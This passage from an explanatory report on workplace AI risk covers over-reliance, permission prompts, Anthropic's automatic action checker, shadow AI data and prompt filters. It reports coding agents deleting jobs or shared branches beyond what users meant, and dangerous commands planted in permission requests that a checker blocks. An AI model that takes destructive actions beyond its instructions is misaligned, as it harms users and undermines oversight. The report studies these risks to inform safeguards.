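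Experience gives users some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
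|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong 30 per cent of the time, which is unlike most products in use, so the size of the drop can't be applied directly to a hospital, let alone a finance office.

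Showing a source next to an answer may make users more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), access to a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's advice, those who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. Physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its source more favourably, so this association does not prove that the citations caused the change. It is still a reason to doubt that Tarnbrook's staff would catch wrong figures simply because the assistant shows where they came from.

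Other trials found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent), and that only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. If all 12 were among the 120, the pathologists adopted roughly 10 per cent of the AI's errors. As with the traps in the agent experiments, the harm depends on how common the errors are as well as on what follows from each one. The trials with planted errors set the error rate at 30 or 50 per cent to study how people respond, so they cannot show how often Tarnbrook's staff would be misled.

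As an assistant's error rate falls, people may also accept a larger share of the remaining errors, because a long run of correct answers builds trust. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate of Tarnbrook's assistant from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, while the share of errors that staff accept rises from 40 per cent to 80 per cent. Accepted errors fall from 4 per cent of answers to 1.6 per cent. Tarnbrook is better off, but its staff now catch only one error in five, so any plan that relies on them to catch serious errors is weaker.

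People can also trust an assistant too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A safeguard that just made staff suspicious would reduce over-reliance, but also much of the assistant's value.

### Whether experts do more damage

Skilled users may make fewer mistakes and still cause more harm, because they have wider access, give agents longer tasks and stop less often to approve each step. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the manager and the engineer each have an agent take 1,000 actions a month. One in 200 of the manager's agent's actions goes wrong, at an average cost of £200, compared with one in 2,000 for the engineer's agent, at an average cost of £20,000. The expected monthly cost is then £1,000 for the manager and £10,000 for the engineer.

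Manager: 1,000 × 1/200 × £200 = £1,000 a month

Engineer: 1,000 × 1/2,000 × £20,000 = £10,000 a month

She makes a tenth as many mistakes but costs Tarnbrook ten times as much. This result depends entirely on what a mistake by each person costs, which depends on what that person's agent can reach and not on skill.

Some evidence suggests that experts delegate more. In the Claude Code records, a typical novice's prompt led the agent to take about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. Much of that gap reflects the kind of work experts do. After controlling for work type, task value, month, occupation and model, Anthropic found 9 per cent more actions for each step up the five-level expertise scale, which compounds to about 41 per cent more over the four steps from novice to expert.

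Experience with the tool also changes how people supervise it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, reports that users with around ten sessions interrupt in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That works well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but not when a single command can delete 300 orders before anyone can intervene.

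People who know a lot about AI also give vague instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another asked it to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete shared copies of the code, though the user may have meant only local ones.

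The hypothesis that experts cause more harm is plausible but untested, because none of these sources measures harm by level of skill. Tarnbrook can still act on it by basing how closely it checks an agent's work on what the agent can damage. A rule based on the user's seniority would exempt the engineer, even though the engineer's agent can reach the live order database.

### How people answer permission requests

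Many agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 per cent. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 in 100 were safe.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

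The testers had less to lose than the engineer would, because they were not working on their own code. People guarding their own database might do better. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with a separate model that automatically checks actions and blocks risky ones. Even so, the decline over a session fits the common complaint that people stop reading messages they see dozens of times a day, and a real working day can be longer than a test session.

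The checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the checker let through, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. If the checker's and testers' failures had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the checker were apparently also harder for people to spot.

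The checker does less well on realistic mistakes. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic warned that the checker was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends that users check changes to live infrastructure themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. People choose the two modes for different kinds of work, so the checker may not account for the whole difference.

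Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed. At Tarnbrook, a policy that staff approve every action would therefore be less accurate a month after installation than on the first day. Tarnbrook can lock these settings centrally.

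Users pay more attention to some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Many of those rejections are probably just changes of mind, and nobody has tested whether people spot danger more reliably in a plan. But it seems sensible for the engineer's agent to ask her once whether to delete 312 orders, rather than 60 times whether it may run a command.

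### Training

Training may help people get more from an assistant, but the evidence is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they also receive training in AI. In the consultants' experiment, some participants received a short introduction to writing prompts. On the problem that was beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were about 60 per cent correct, compared with 70 per cent for those who had the model without the introduction. Advice on using a tool can apparently raise people's confidence in it faster than it improves their judgement.

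The closest analogy to training staff to use AI safely is training them against phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, and no trial of comparable size tests whether training staff to use AI prevents accidents at work. The hospital group sent staff ten simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training, depending on their assigned group, which stayed the same throughout the trial.

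The anti-phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. How recently an employee had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. One reason was that staff paid little attention to the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than 24 per cent. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click next time, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The content of the email mattered far more. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 1.82 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, and 30.8 per cent on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Another large study, *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (2025), reached the conclusion stated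 in its title.

The analogy is limited because a phishing email is a deliberate deception by a stranger, while an assistant's error is usually an accident in a tool the employee chose to use. Staff use an assistant every day, so they can practise and see the results, and it is in their own interest to learn to use it well. Ho and colleagues also tested brief lessons that appeared only after a mistake, which are very different from an afternoon with a colleague who explains how Tarnbrook's files work. In both cases, though, a busy person has to notice one bad item among many good ones. The researchers recommend technical measures for that problem, such as password managers that work only on the correct website, because they protect people who are not paying attention.

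Training is more likely to fix gaps in knowledge than lapses of attention. The engineer will probably remember that a new session starts without the old instructions, because the fact is simple and she will use it every week. If she is told to read every permission request carefully, she is much less likely to still be doing so by the sixtieth request of the day.

### Warnings and forced checks

A warning can help if it singles out the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than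 the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

It also used a far higher error rate than most offices would tolerate, and this affects how useful warnings are. Suppose a warning system flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of right ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would produce:

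| | Half the answers are wrong | 2% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 95% | 27% |

The warning system is equally good in both cases, but in the second, nearly three in four warnings are false, so the clerk would soon learn to ignore them. Tarnbrook could limit warnings to answers that affect money or personal data, where false alarms are worth tolerating.

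Explanations are a weaker remedy. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A forced check makes the user do something before the work can continue, such as giving their own answer before seeing the assistant's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers some indirect support for asking for the user's answer first. Physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but were more easily misled when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it. The researchers did not test a compulsory first answer. Such a step would slow the clerk down on every invoice, so it makes more sense for a few consequential decisions, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

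The design of the check also affects whether it gets done. A hurried clerk can tick a box labelled "I have phoned the supplier" as automatically as the testers approved their commands. If the software instead asks for the name of the person he spoke to and sends the change to a colleague for release, he has to do some of the checking to finish the form.

### The AI literacy duty in the European Union

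The European Union's AI Act covers staff knowledge of AI at both providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Tarnbrook is British, but it would be a deployer if it gave its assistants to staff at a sales office in Rotterdam. Under the original Article 4, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf.

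Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 softened this duty, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. They must still consider those people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the systems, and whom the systems will affect. The amendments add that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, the duty remains binding as a compromise between the voluntary version the Council of the EU wanted and the European Parliament's more prescriptive one.

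In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains that the Act does not require a standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends identifying who uses which systems and for what, fitting the measures to those people, and keeping records. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This is mainly knowledge of AI systems, so a good course would teach the engineer about sessions but would not necessarily teach the manager how programs store a running total or tell the clerk to phone the supplier. Tarnbrook could test whether its course had any effect by occasionally giving staff a harmless wrong answer and counting how many notice.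 An attendance list would satisfy part of the regulator's advice on records, but it would not show that staff can spot wrong answers. The physicians in Pakistan had all attended their course, and wrong answers still misled some of them.

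## What usage records and surveys show

Usage records and surveys reflect ordinary work more closely than experiments with planted errors do. They mostly measure what staff put into AI tools, including the outside tools and personal accounts that make up shadow AI.

### What a log can record and a survey can ask

Suppose Tarnbrook's finance clerk copies a supplier's letter containing bank details into the free version of ChatGPT and asks for a polite reply. Security software in his browser may log the time, the website, the account he signed in with and the fact that the text included a bank account number. It doesn't log that he thought Tarnbrook allowed this, or that he later presented the reply as his own work. If he photographs the letter with his own phone and uses ChatGPT there, the software logs nothing.

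A survey can ask about all of this, including the phone. But the clerk has to remember the letter, realise it was sensitive and be willing to admit what he did. If he never noticed the bank details, he will honestly answer "never". Surveys are therefore likely to miss some of the accidents that matter most with ordinary users.

Many organisations have no useful records of their own. According to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations in IBM's latest study said they lacked the governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. Most public figures come from companies that sell monitoring software or security services.

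### What staff enter into AI tools

Verizon, a telecoms company with a security business, publishes a yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. Security Point Break (2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition, source code was the most common type of data that staff submitted to outside AI models, followed by images and structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of the rule violations involving unauthorised AI. The use of unauthorised AI, known as shadow AI, was the third most common harmful or risky act by non-malicious insiders, and its share was four times that of the previous year.

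These figures come from data loss prevention software, which treats outgoing data as sensitive only if it matches a rule. Software recognises source code more easily than a sentence about closing a depot, so the ranking may partly reflect what the rules detect well. A company that writes its first rule for AI websites in March will record its first violations in March, even if staff have behaved the same way for a year. The same caution applies to Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report 2026* (2026), in which the rate of violations linked to generative AI doubled in 2025.

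LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data in 6.48 per cent of conversations. Personal data appeared in 5.81 per cent, financial data in 0.96 per cent, and IT and security data, such as software passwords, in 0.94 per cent. Personal data includes employees' names and email addresses, so a request to shorten an email to a named colleague could count. Akamai bought LayerX and used LayerX's data in its own *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), so the two reports are not independent evidence.

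Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) gives a figure six times as high, 39.7 per cent of interactions. TechIntelPro describes the same figure as a share of "data movements into AI". That would explain part of the gap, because LayerX would count a typed question with no attachment as a conversation, but Cyberhaven might not count it as a data movement.

| | Verizon, 2026 edition | LayerX and Akamai | Cyberhaven |
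|---|---|---|---|
| Whose activity | Employees using company devices | Employees at LayerX's customers; number not given | Employees at Cyberhaven's customers |
| Period | 2025 | Not given | December 2025 to June 2026 for the mid-year update |
| What it counts | Violations of data rules | Conversations | Movements of data into AI tools |
| What is "sensitive" | Whatever the rules cover | Personal, financial and IT security data, including names | A broad category that includes proprietary information |
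| Main result | Source code is the most common type | 6.48% contain sensitive data | 39.7% involve sensitive data |
| Commercial interest | Sells security services | Sell software that monitors and controls AI use | Sells data-protection software |

The dates also matter because AI tools change quickly. Verizon (2026) acknowledges that its data predates the newest models. The breaches in the 2026 edition occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six Month Update* (2026) is more recent but covers only the company's own customers. These customers already pay for data protection and may differ from other companies.

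LayerX also found sensitive data in 8.38 per cent of ChatGPT conversations and 3.65 per cent of those with Microsoft 365 Copilot. It suggests that consumer tools tend to have higher rates, but for Google's Gemini the rate was higher in the enterprise version (6.14 per cent) than in the consumer one (4.50 per cent). Staff may put more sensitive material into a tool because their employer has approved it. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek had the highest rate, 12.63 per cent, but so few people used it that it accounted for only about half a per cent of all sensitive conversations, compared with roughly 70 per cent for ChatGPT.

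### How much goes through personal accounts

Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 15 per cent of employees used generative AI, and that 72 per cent of those used a non-corporate email address, according to IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles*. The 2026 edition found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, "authorized or not", and that 67 per cent of users were on non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026).

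The share on non-corporate accounts fell slightly, but the number of people using them probably rose a great deal. If each year's second percentage applies to the group in the first, then

2025 edition: 15% × 72% = 10.8% of employees

2026 edition: 45% × 67% = 30.2% of employees

For a company of Tarnbrook's size, that is an increase from 216 people to about 600. The comparison is rough because the two editions may define a user differently.

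Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) presents the breadth of its data as an advantage over reports by single suppliers. That advantage may not extend to its figures on AI accounts, which a blog post, Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, attributes to the browser records of one company, Keep Aware. According to the post, over half of all prompts went to personal accounts, but only 23 per cent of uploads of sensitive data went through personal or unverified ones. If the post has the figures right, either staff are more careful with sensitive material or much of the activity on personal accounts is unrelated to work.

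In LayerX's data, 47.11 per cent of conversations took place through personal accounts. Another 7.6 per cent (14.39 per cent of those under corporate identities) involved users who signed in with a work email address but had a personal licence. Together, the two groups account for about 55 per cent of all conversations. The clerk would belong to the second group if he opened a free account with his Tarnbrook email address. His login would look official, but Tarnbrook would have no contract with the supplier and no say in how long it kept his data.

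LayerX says that suppliers train their models on data from such licences, but whether they do depends on the supplier's terms and the user's settings, which LayerX does not report.

Other records give much lower numbers. Cyberhaven found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. It reports that 32.3 per cent of ChatGPT use was on personal accounts, while LayerX reports that 61.86 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were. Neither publishes enough detail to explain the difference. Tarnbrook would learn more from a month of its own sign-in records than from averaging the two figures.

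### Whether a few heavy users cause most of the exposure

Akamai's press release *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security* (2026) claims that a group of "power users" is driving "the vast majority of enterprise AI exposure". The report behind it recommends that companies concentrate their controls on those people, which would make a small security team's work easier if the claim is true.

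The published figures show that use is uneven. The average user had 36 conversations, half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5 per cent had at least 144 each. These numbers also limit how large the top group's share can be. It must have had at least

5% × 144 ÷ 36 = 20% of conversations

For the upper limit, assume that everyone else had as few conversations as the figures allow. The bottom half would have one each and the next 45 per cent would have 12 each, which contributes 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9 to the average of 36. The top group would then have

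(36 − 5.9) ÷ 36 ≈ 84% of conversations

The true share could be anywhere between these limits. Even a precise figure would describe only conversations, and a clerk who uploads the payroll once exposes more than someone who has 200 conversations about spreadsheet formulas. Neither Akamai nor LayerX reports how much of the sensitive data came from heavy users.

Heavy users deserve attention because they have more opportunities to make a mistake. But monitoring only the top 5 per cent at Tarnbrook would cover at most 100 people and could easily miss the clerk, who is new and has hardly used the tool.

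### What employees admit

The largest survey of the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Over 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. KPMG helped fund the research, which the university team says it conducted independently. The survey was anonymous, and the latest answers are dated 2024 in its comparisons over time.

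Among employees who used AI at work, 48 per cent had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer information, into a public AI tool. This includes 14 per cent who said they did so "rarely", so about a third did it at least sometimes. Another common practice was relying on AI output without evaluating it, which 66 per cent had done, again including people who did so only rarely. And 57 per cent had not disclosed some of their AI use, for example by avoiding mention of it or presenting its output as their own. Browser records could hardly reveal this concealment, because it happens after the text leaves the browser.

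Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people under-report such behaviour to look better. Other features of the survey push the numbers up, because it counts one careless upload in two years the same as a daily habit, and "company information" could include a sales figure the company has already published.

The answers also suggest that much shadow AI results from employees not knowing the rules. Fifty-six per cent of employees who used AI had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and almost one employee in five did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI.

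Employees with training in AI reported more inappropriate or complacent use than those without (63 per cent against 46), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often employees used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to evaluate AI output critically (53 per cent against 40). Training may make people overconfident, or it may help them recognise and so report more of their own mistakes, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In a statistical model of critical engagement, knowledge of AI predicted more checking and trust in AI predicted less, which fits the experiments on over-reliance.

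A smaller survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, which sells training and software in this area, found a similar level of disclosure. Of the 6,500 people polled in seven countries, 43 per cent said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*.

Better sampling can make survey results more representative, but it doesn't make respondents more candid about what they upload. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* draws on a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults from an Ipsos panel. Ipsos recruits the panel by sampling addresses rather than accepting volunteers, which reduces the risk that keen AI users are over-represented.

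### Whether records and surveys contradict each other

At first sight, 48 per cent of employees and 6.48 per cent of conversations look incompatible. But the first figure counts people who have ever entered company information, and the second counts conversations. Suppose that each conversation has a 6.48 per cent chance of containing sensitive data, independently of the others. A typical user in LayerX's data, with 12 conversations, would then have entered some at least once with probability

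1 − 0.9352¹² ≈ 55 per cent

This is close to the survey result. With LayerX's rate for financial data alone, 0.96 per cent, the answer falls to

1 − 0.9904¹² ≈ 11 per cent

The two methods give similar results if employees understood "company information" to be about as broad as LayerX's whole category, and very different ones if they understood it as something like financial data. The calculation also ignores that LayerX includes approved tools while the survey question covered only public ones, and that people who paste in one customer list are probably more likely to paste in another.

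The disagreement over approved tools is harder to resolve. In the Melbourne survey, 70 per cent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer. In LayerX's more recent data, most conversations took place under corporate identities. Companies may have bought many more licences in between. Employees may also use AI on private phones and computers, which LayerX can't monitor. If so, part of the apparent progress in the records would be activity that had moved to those devices.

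### Whether bans push use out of sight

Many security specialists argue that banning outside AI tools only moves their use to places the company can't monitor. Chris Novak of Verizon told IT Brew that when companies block everything, "we usually find people just go around it". He prefers to allow access and monitor what staff submit. IT Brew also cites a survey by the employment company G-P, in which 35 per cent of business leaders said they would use AI tools even without authorisation. Both pieces of evidence are limited, because Novak's clients tend to call after something has gone wrong and the survey measured only what people said they would do.

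The Melbourne survey appears to offer stronger support. Among employees who used AI in organisations that banned generative AI, 67 per cent reported uploading company information or otherwise breaking the rules. The figure was 56 per cent where a policy guided the technology's use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans "may be ineffective".

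This comparison can't show that bans fail. Under a ban, any use of generative AI breaks a rule, while an employee with no policy has fewer rules to break. Companies with the most sensitive data may also be the most likely to impose a ban. And the percentages leave out everyone who obeyed the ban and stopped using AI, because the questions were only for people who use it. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter:

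| | Ban | No policy |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| Those who use AI | 30 | 70 |
| Share of users who report the behaviour | 67% | 33% |
| Employees who report the behaviour | 20 | 23 |

Users are twice as likely to behave badly under the ban, but fewer people do so overall. The survey shows that bans do not stop everyone.

Tarnbrook's browser records also couldn't show whether blocking ChatGPT on company computers would make staff stop using it or switch to their phones. Recorded use would drop to almost nothing in both cases. An anonymous survey before and after the block would be more informative. Tarnbrook could also check whether employees still produce as much text as before, although that would be a crude measure.

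### Whether an approved tool reduces shadow AI

The alternative to a ban is to offer staff an approved assistant good enough that they don't want another. LayerX found that 90.55 per cent of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot and 98.15 per cent of those with Gemini Enterprise took place under corporate identities, compared with 38.14 per cent for ChatGPT. This gap is unsurprising because companies buy the first two for their staff. The figures show that people who use the approved tool usually do so through their corporate account, but not whether they have stopped using other tools.

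Many people use both free public AI tools and tools provided by their employer. In the Melbourne survey, the shares who used each add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent used both. In LayerX's data, nearly 30 per cent of users had more than one AI assistant. Cyberhaven found that its average customer used 47.6 generative AI applications in the first half of 2026, down from 50.5 a year earlier, and calls this "a possible sign of tool consolidation". The fall is small, and it doesn't show whether use of personal accounts changed.

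It is still plausible that providing an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones, because someone who uses ChatGPT only because the company offers nothing has less reason to do so once it offers something similar. An approved tool won't help much if it is worse at the task, or if staff want to keep their questions private from their employer. A clerk might prefer his personal account for questions he is embarrassed to ask.

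Tarnbrook could test this cheaply when it next introduces a tool by giving it first to a randomly chosen half of its departments, then comparing the use of personal accounts in the two halves for three months. An approved tool would not remove the risk of oversharing inside the company, so a fall in shadow AI would not mean an equal fall in harm.

### Filters that check prompts

A prompt filter inspects what an employee is about to send and can block it, remove part of it or display a warning. Filters are attractive for ordinary users because they can catch a mistake before the data leaves, even if the employee has not noticed it.

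*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with three stages. The first looks for fixed patterns, such as card numbers and the keys that programs use to log in to other services. The second uses a language-processing method called named entity recognition to find names of people, customers or projects from their context. The third compares the prompt with a map of the company's own documents and projects. The filter then blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. It also checks the model's answers.

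In one SafeGPT example, an engineer with a login error pastes the whole error message, including a live key, into an assistant. SafeGPT blocks the prompt and shows the reason. The engineer replaces the key with a placeholder and gets useful advice. Tarnbrook's engineer could easily make the same mistake, and a filter is most likely to help in this kind of case because keys have a recognisable format.

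The paper's headline results are that the filter catches 87 per cent of unsafe prompts, that 92 per cent of its alarms are correct and that it wrongly flags fewer than 12 per cent of safe prompts. Its detailed results are much worse. On invented prompts containing personal data, it caught 70 per cent and raised no false alarms, while pattern matching alone caught 66.7 per cent. On a set meant to resemble work in healthcare, finance and other businesses, its percentages correspond to the following counts:

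| Filter | Caught, of 22 unsafe prompts | Wrongly flagged, of 28 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 15 | 22 |
| Pattern matching | 15 | 14 |
| Keyword blocking | 22 | 14 |
| Named entity recognition | 6 | 0 |

SafeGPT did worse than a simple keyword list on both measures, although the keyword list caught only 40 per cent of personal data. Desai and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the map of company documents, which led the filter to flag internal project names in harmless prompts. They describe this as a deliberate preference for caution. The comparison used only 50 prompts, all synthetic, so the ranking could easily change in another test.

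The false alarms would be a serious problem at work. Tarnbrook's staff make 20,000 requests a day. If 6 per cent of these contained sensitive data, a filter that performed as SafeGPT did on the business prompts would catch about 820 of the 1,200 sensitive requests and wrongly flag nearly 14,800 of the other 18,800. As with permission requests, staff would probably stop reading the warnings or use their phones to ask their questions instead. SafeGPT can learn from users' corrections, but Desai and colleagues did not test it in a working company.

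Akamai notes that older filters check whole files, so copying and pasting gets around them. A filter on the approved assistant would also miss the activity of AI browser extensions, which can read a page without anyone sending a prompt. LayerX found that between 10 and 18 per cent of users had an AI extension, depending on company size. Nearly three-quarters of these extensions asked for high or critical levels of permission.

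Tarnbrook's most defensible choice is to block only what software can recognise reliably, such as live keys and card numbers. When Desai and colleagues removed pattern matching from SafeGPT, the share of personal-data prompts it caught fell from 70 to 15 per cent, while removing either of the more sophisticated stages made no difference. For everything else, Tarnbrook could run the filter for a month without showing warnings, have someone review a sample of what it flags, and then turn on warnings only for categories where most flags are correct.

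## What staff turnover adds to the risk

When employees change jobs or leave, their old access and agents can cause harm long after everyone has forgotten setting them up. Prompt filters and permission requests can miss this risk because they deal with what one employee does at one moment.

### Joiners, movers and leavers

The clerk did not know that finance staff phone a supplier before changing its bank details, because nobody had written the rule down. An assistant can make this kind of ignorance last longer. He asked it instead of the colleague at the next desk, who would have mentioned the phone call. He is also badly placed to judge what the assistant finds. If it answers a question about overseas payments from a 2019 procedure, a longer-serving colleague might notice that Tarnbrook no longer uses the bank named in the procedure.

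New staff may also have too much access from their first day, for instance because a busy administrator copies the permissions of somebody more senior. In a 2026 survey of UK organisations by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, 34 per cent admitted to knowingly giving users broader access (Horton, 2026, *Biggest cyber threat coming from inside the house*).

The evidence in this section doesn't show that new staff cause more accidents. The experiments on expertise measured skill at a task or years in a profession rather than time at an organisation, and a radiologist with twenty years' experience can still be new to a hospital. None of the turnover surveys discussed below compares the errors of new and long-serving staff. Newcomers may be more careful, and they have had less time to accumulate access to systems and data.

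Staff who move between teams accumulate the most access. Suppose a buyer at Tarnbrook who negotiates the price of pump castings transfers to the sales team. He no longer needs the supplier contracts, but nobody removes his access to them, and the sales team gives him access to its own folders. Two months later he asks the assistant to draft a quotation. It finds what Tarnbrook pays for the castings and includes the figure in a note explaining the price, and he sends the note to the customer. Moves are easy to overlook because nobody has to close an account or collect a laptop. There is often a good reason to leave the old access in place for a few weeks, while the employee helps his replacement, and then nobody remembers to remove it.

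In an older Dimensional Research survey of more than 900 IT security professionals, reported by IoT Now, 70 per cent were not confident that everyone who left or changed roles had their old access removed or changed in time. Only 14 per cent removed access immediately when someone's employment status changed. The confidence question covered people who left and people who changed roles together, so it can't show which group is the bigger problem.

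Suppose the engineer resigns, and Tarnbrook disables her account on her last day. A script she wrote still sends the overnight stock figures to an AI service, using a key she created. A reporting tool she connected to the order database still reads from it. Her old team still pastes code into a shared prompt in which she told the assistant to ignore warnings from a test system that Tarnbrook is about to replace.

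Valence Security's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026) lists other things that disabling a central account can miss, such as separate logins to services like GitHub and Salesforce, and public links to files. It argues that these gaps widen during layoffs, when administrators are rushed and HR and IT may not share everything with each other. Valence sells security software and gives no figures, but a company could easily check the items on its list.

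### What closing an account does to an agent

An agent has to prove to each system that it is allowed in. The manager's warranty agent uses an access token obtained through his account, the same kind of token that the clerk's assistant uses to open files. If Tarnbrook disables the manager's account, the agent can't get a new token and stops working when the current one expires.

The engineer's script has its own credentials, such as a service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) or an API key (a long secret string that the program sends with every request). The receiving system checks that the key is valid but may not check whether the person who created it still works at Tarnbrook, so the script can keep running after the engineer leaves.

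| How the agent gets in | The builder leaves and the account closes | The builder changes role |
|---|---|---|
| Through the builder's account | It stops | It keeps running, and gains whatever access the new job brings |
| With its own credentials | It keeps running | It keeps running with the same access |

Suppliers differ on whether an API key keeps working after the person who created it leaves. In October 2025, Anthropic explained that its keys persist because they belong to the organisation, not to individual users. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, follows the same principle for organisation-wide keys, according to its *Status of API tokens/keys*. Deepgram's *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys* explains that former team members can't retain access through keys they created, and that demoting someone can reduce what that person's keys may do.

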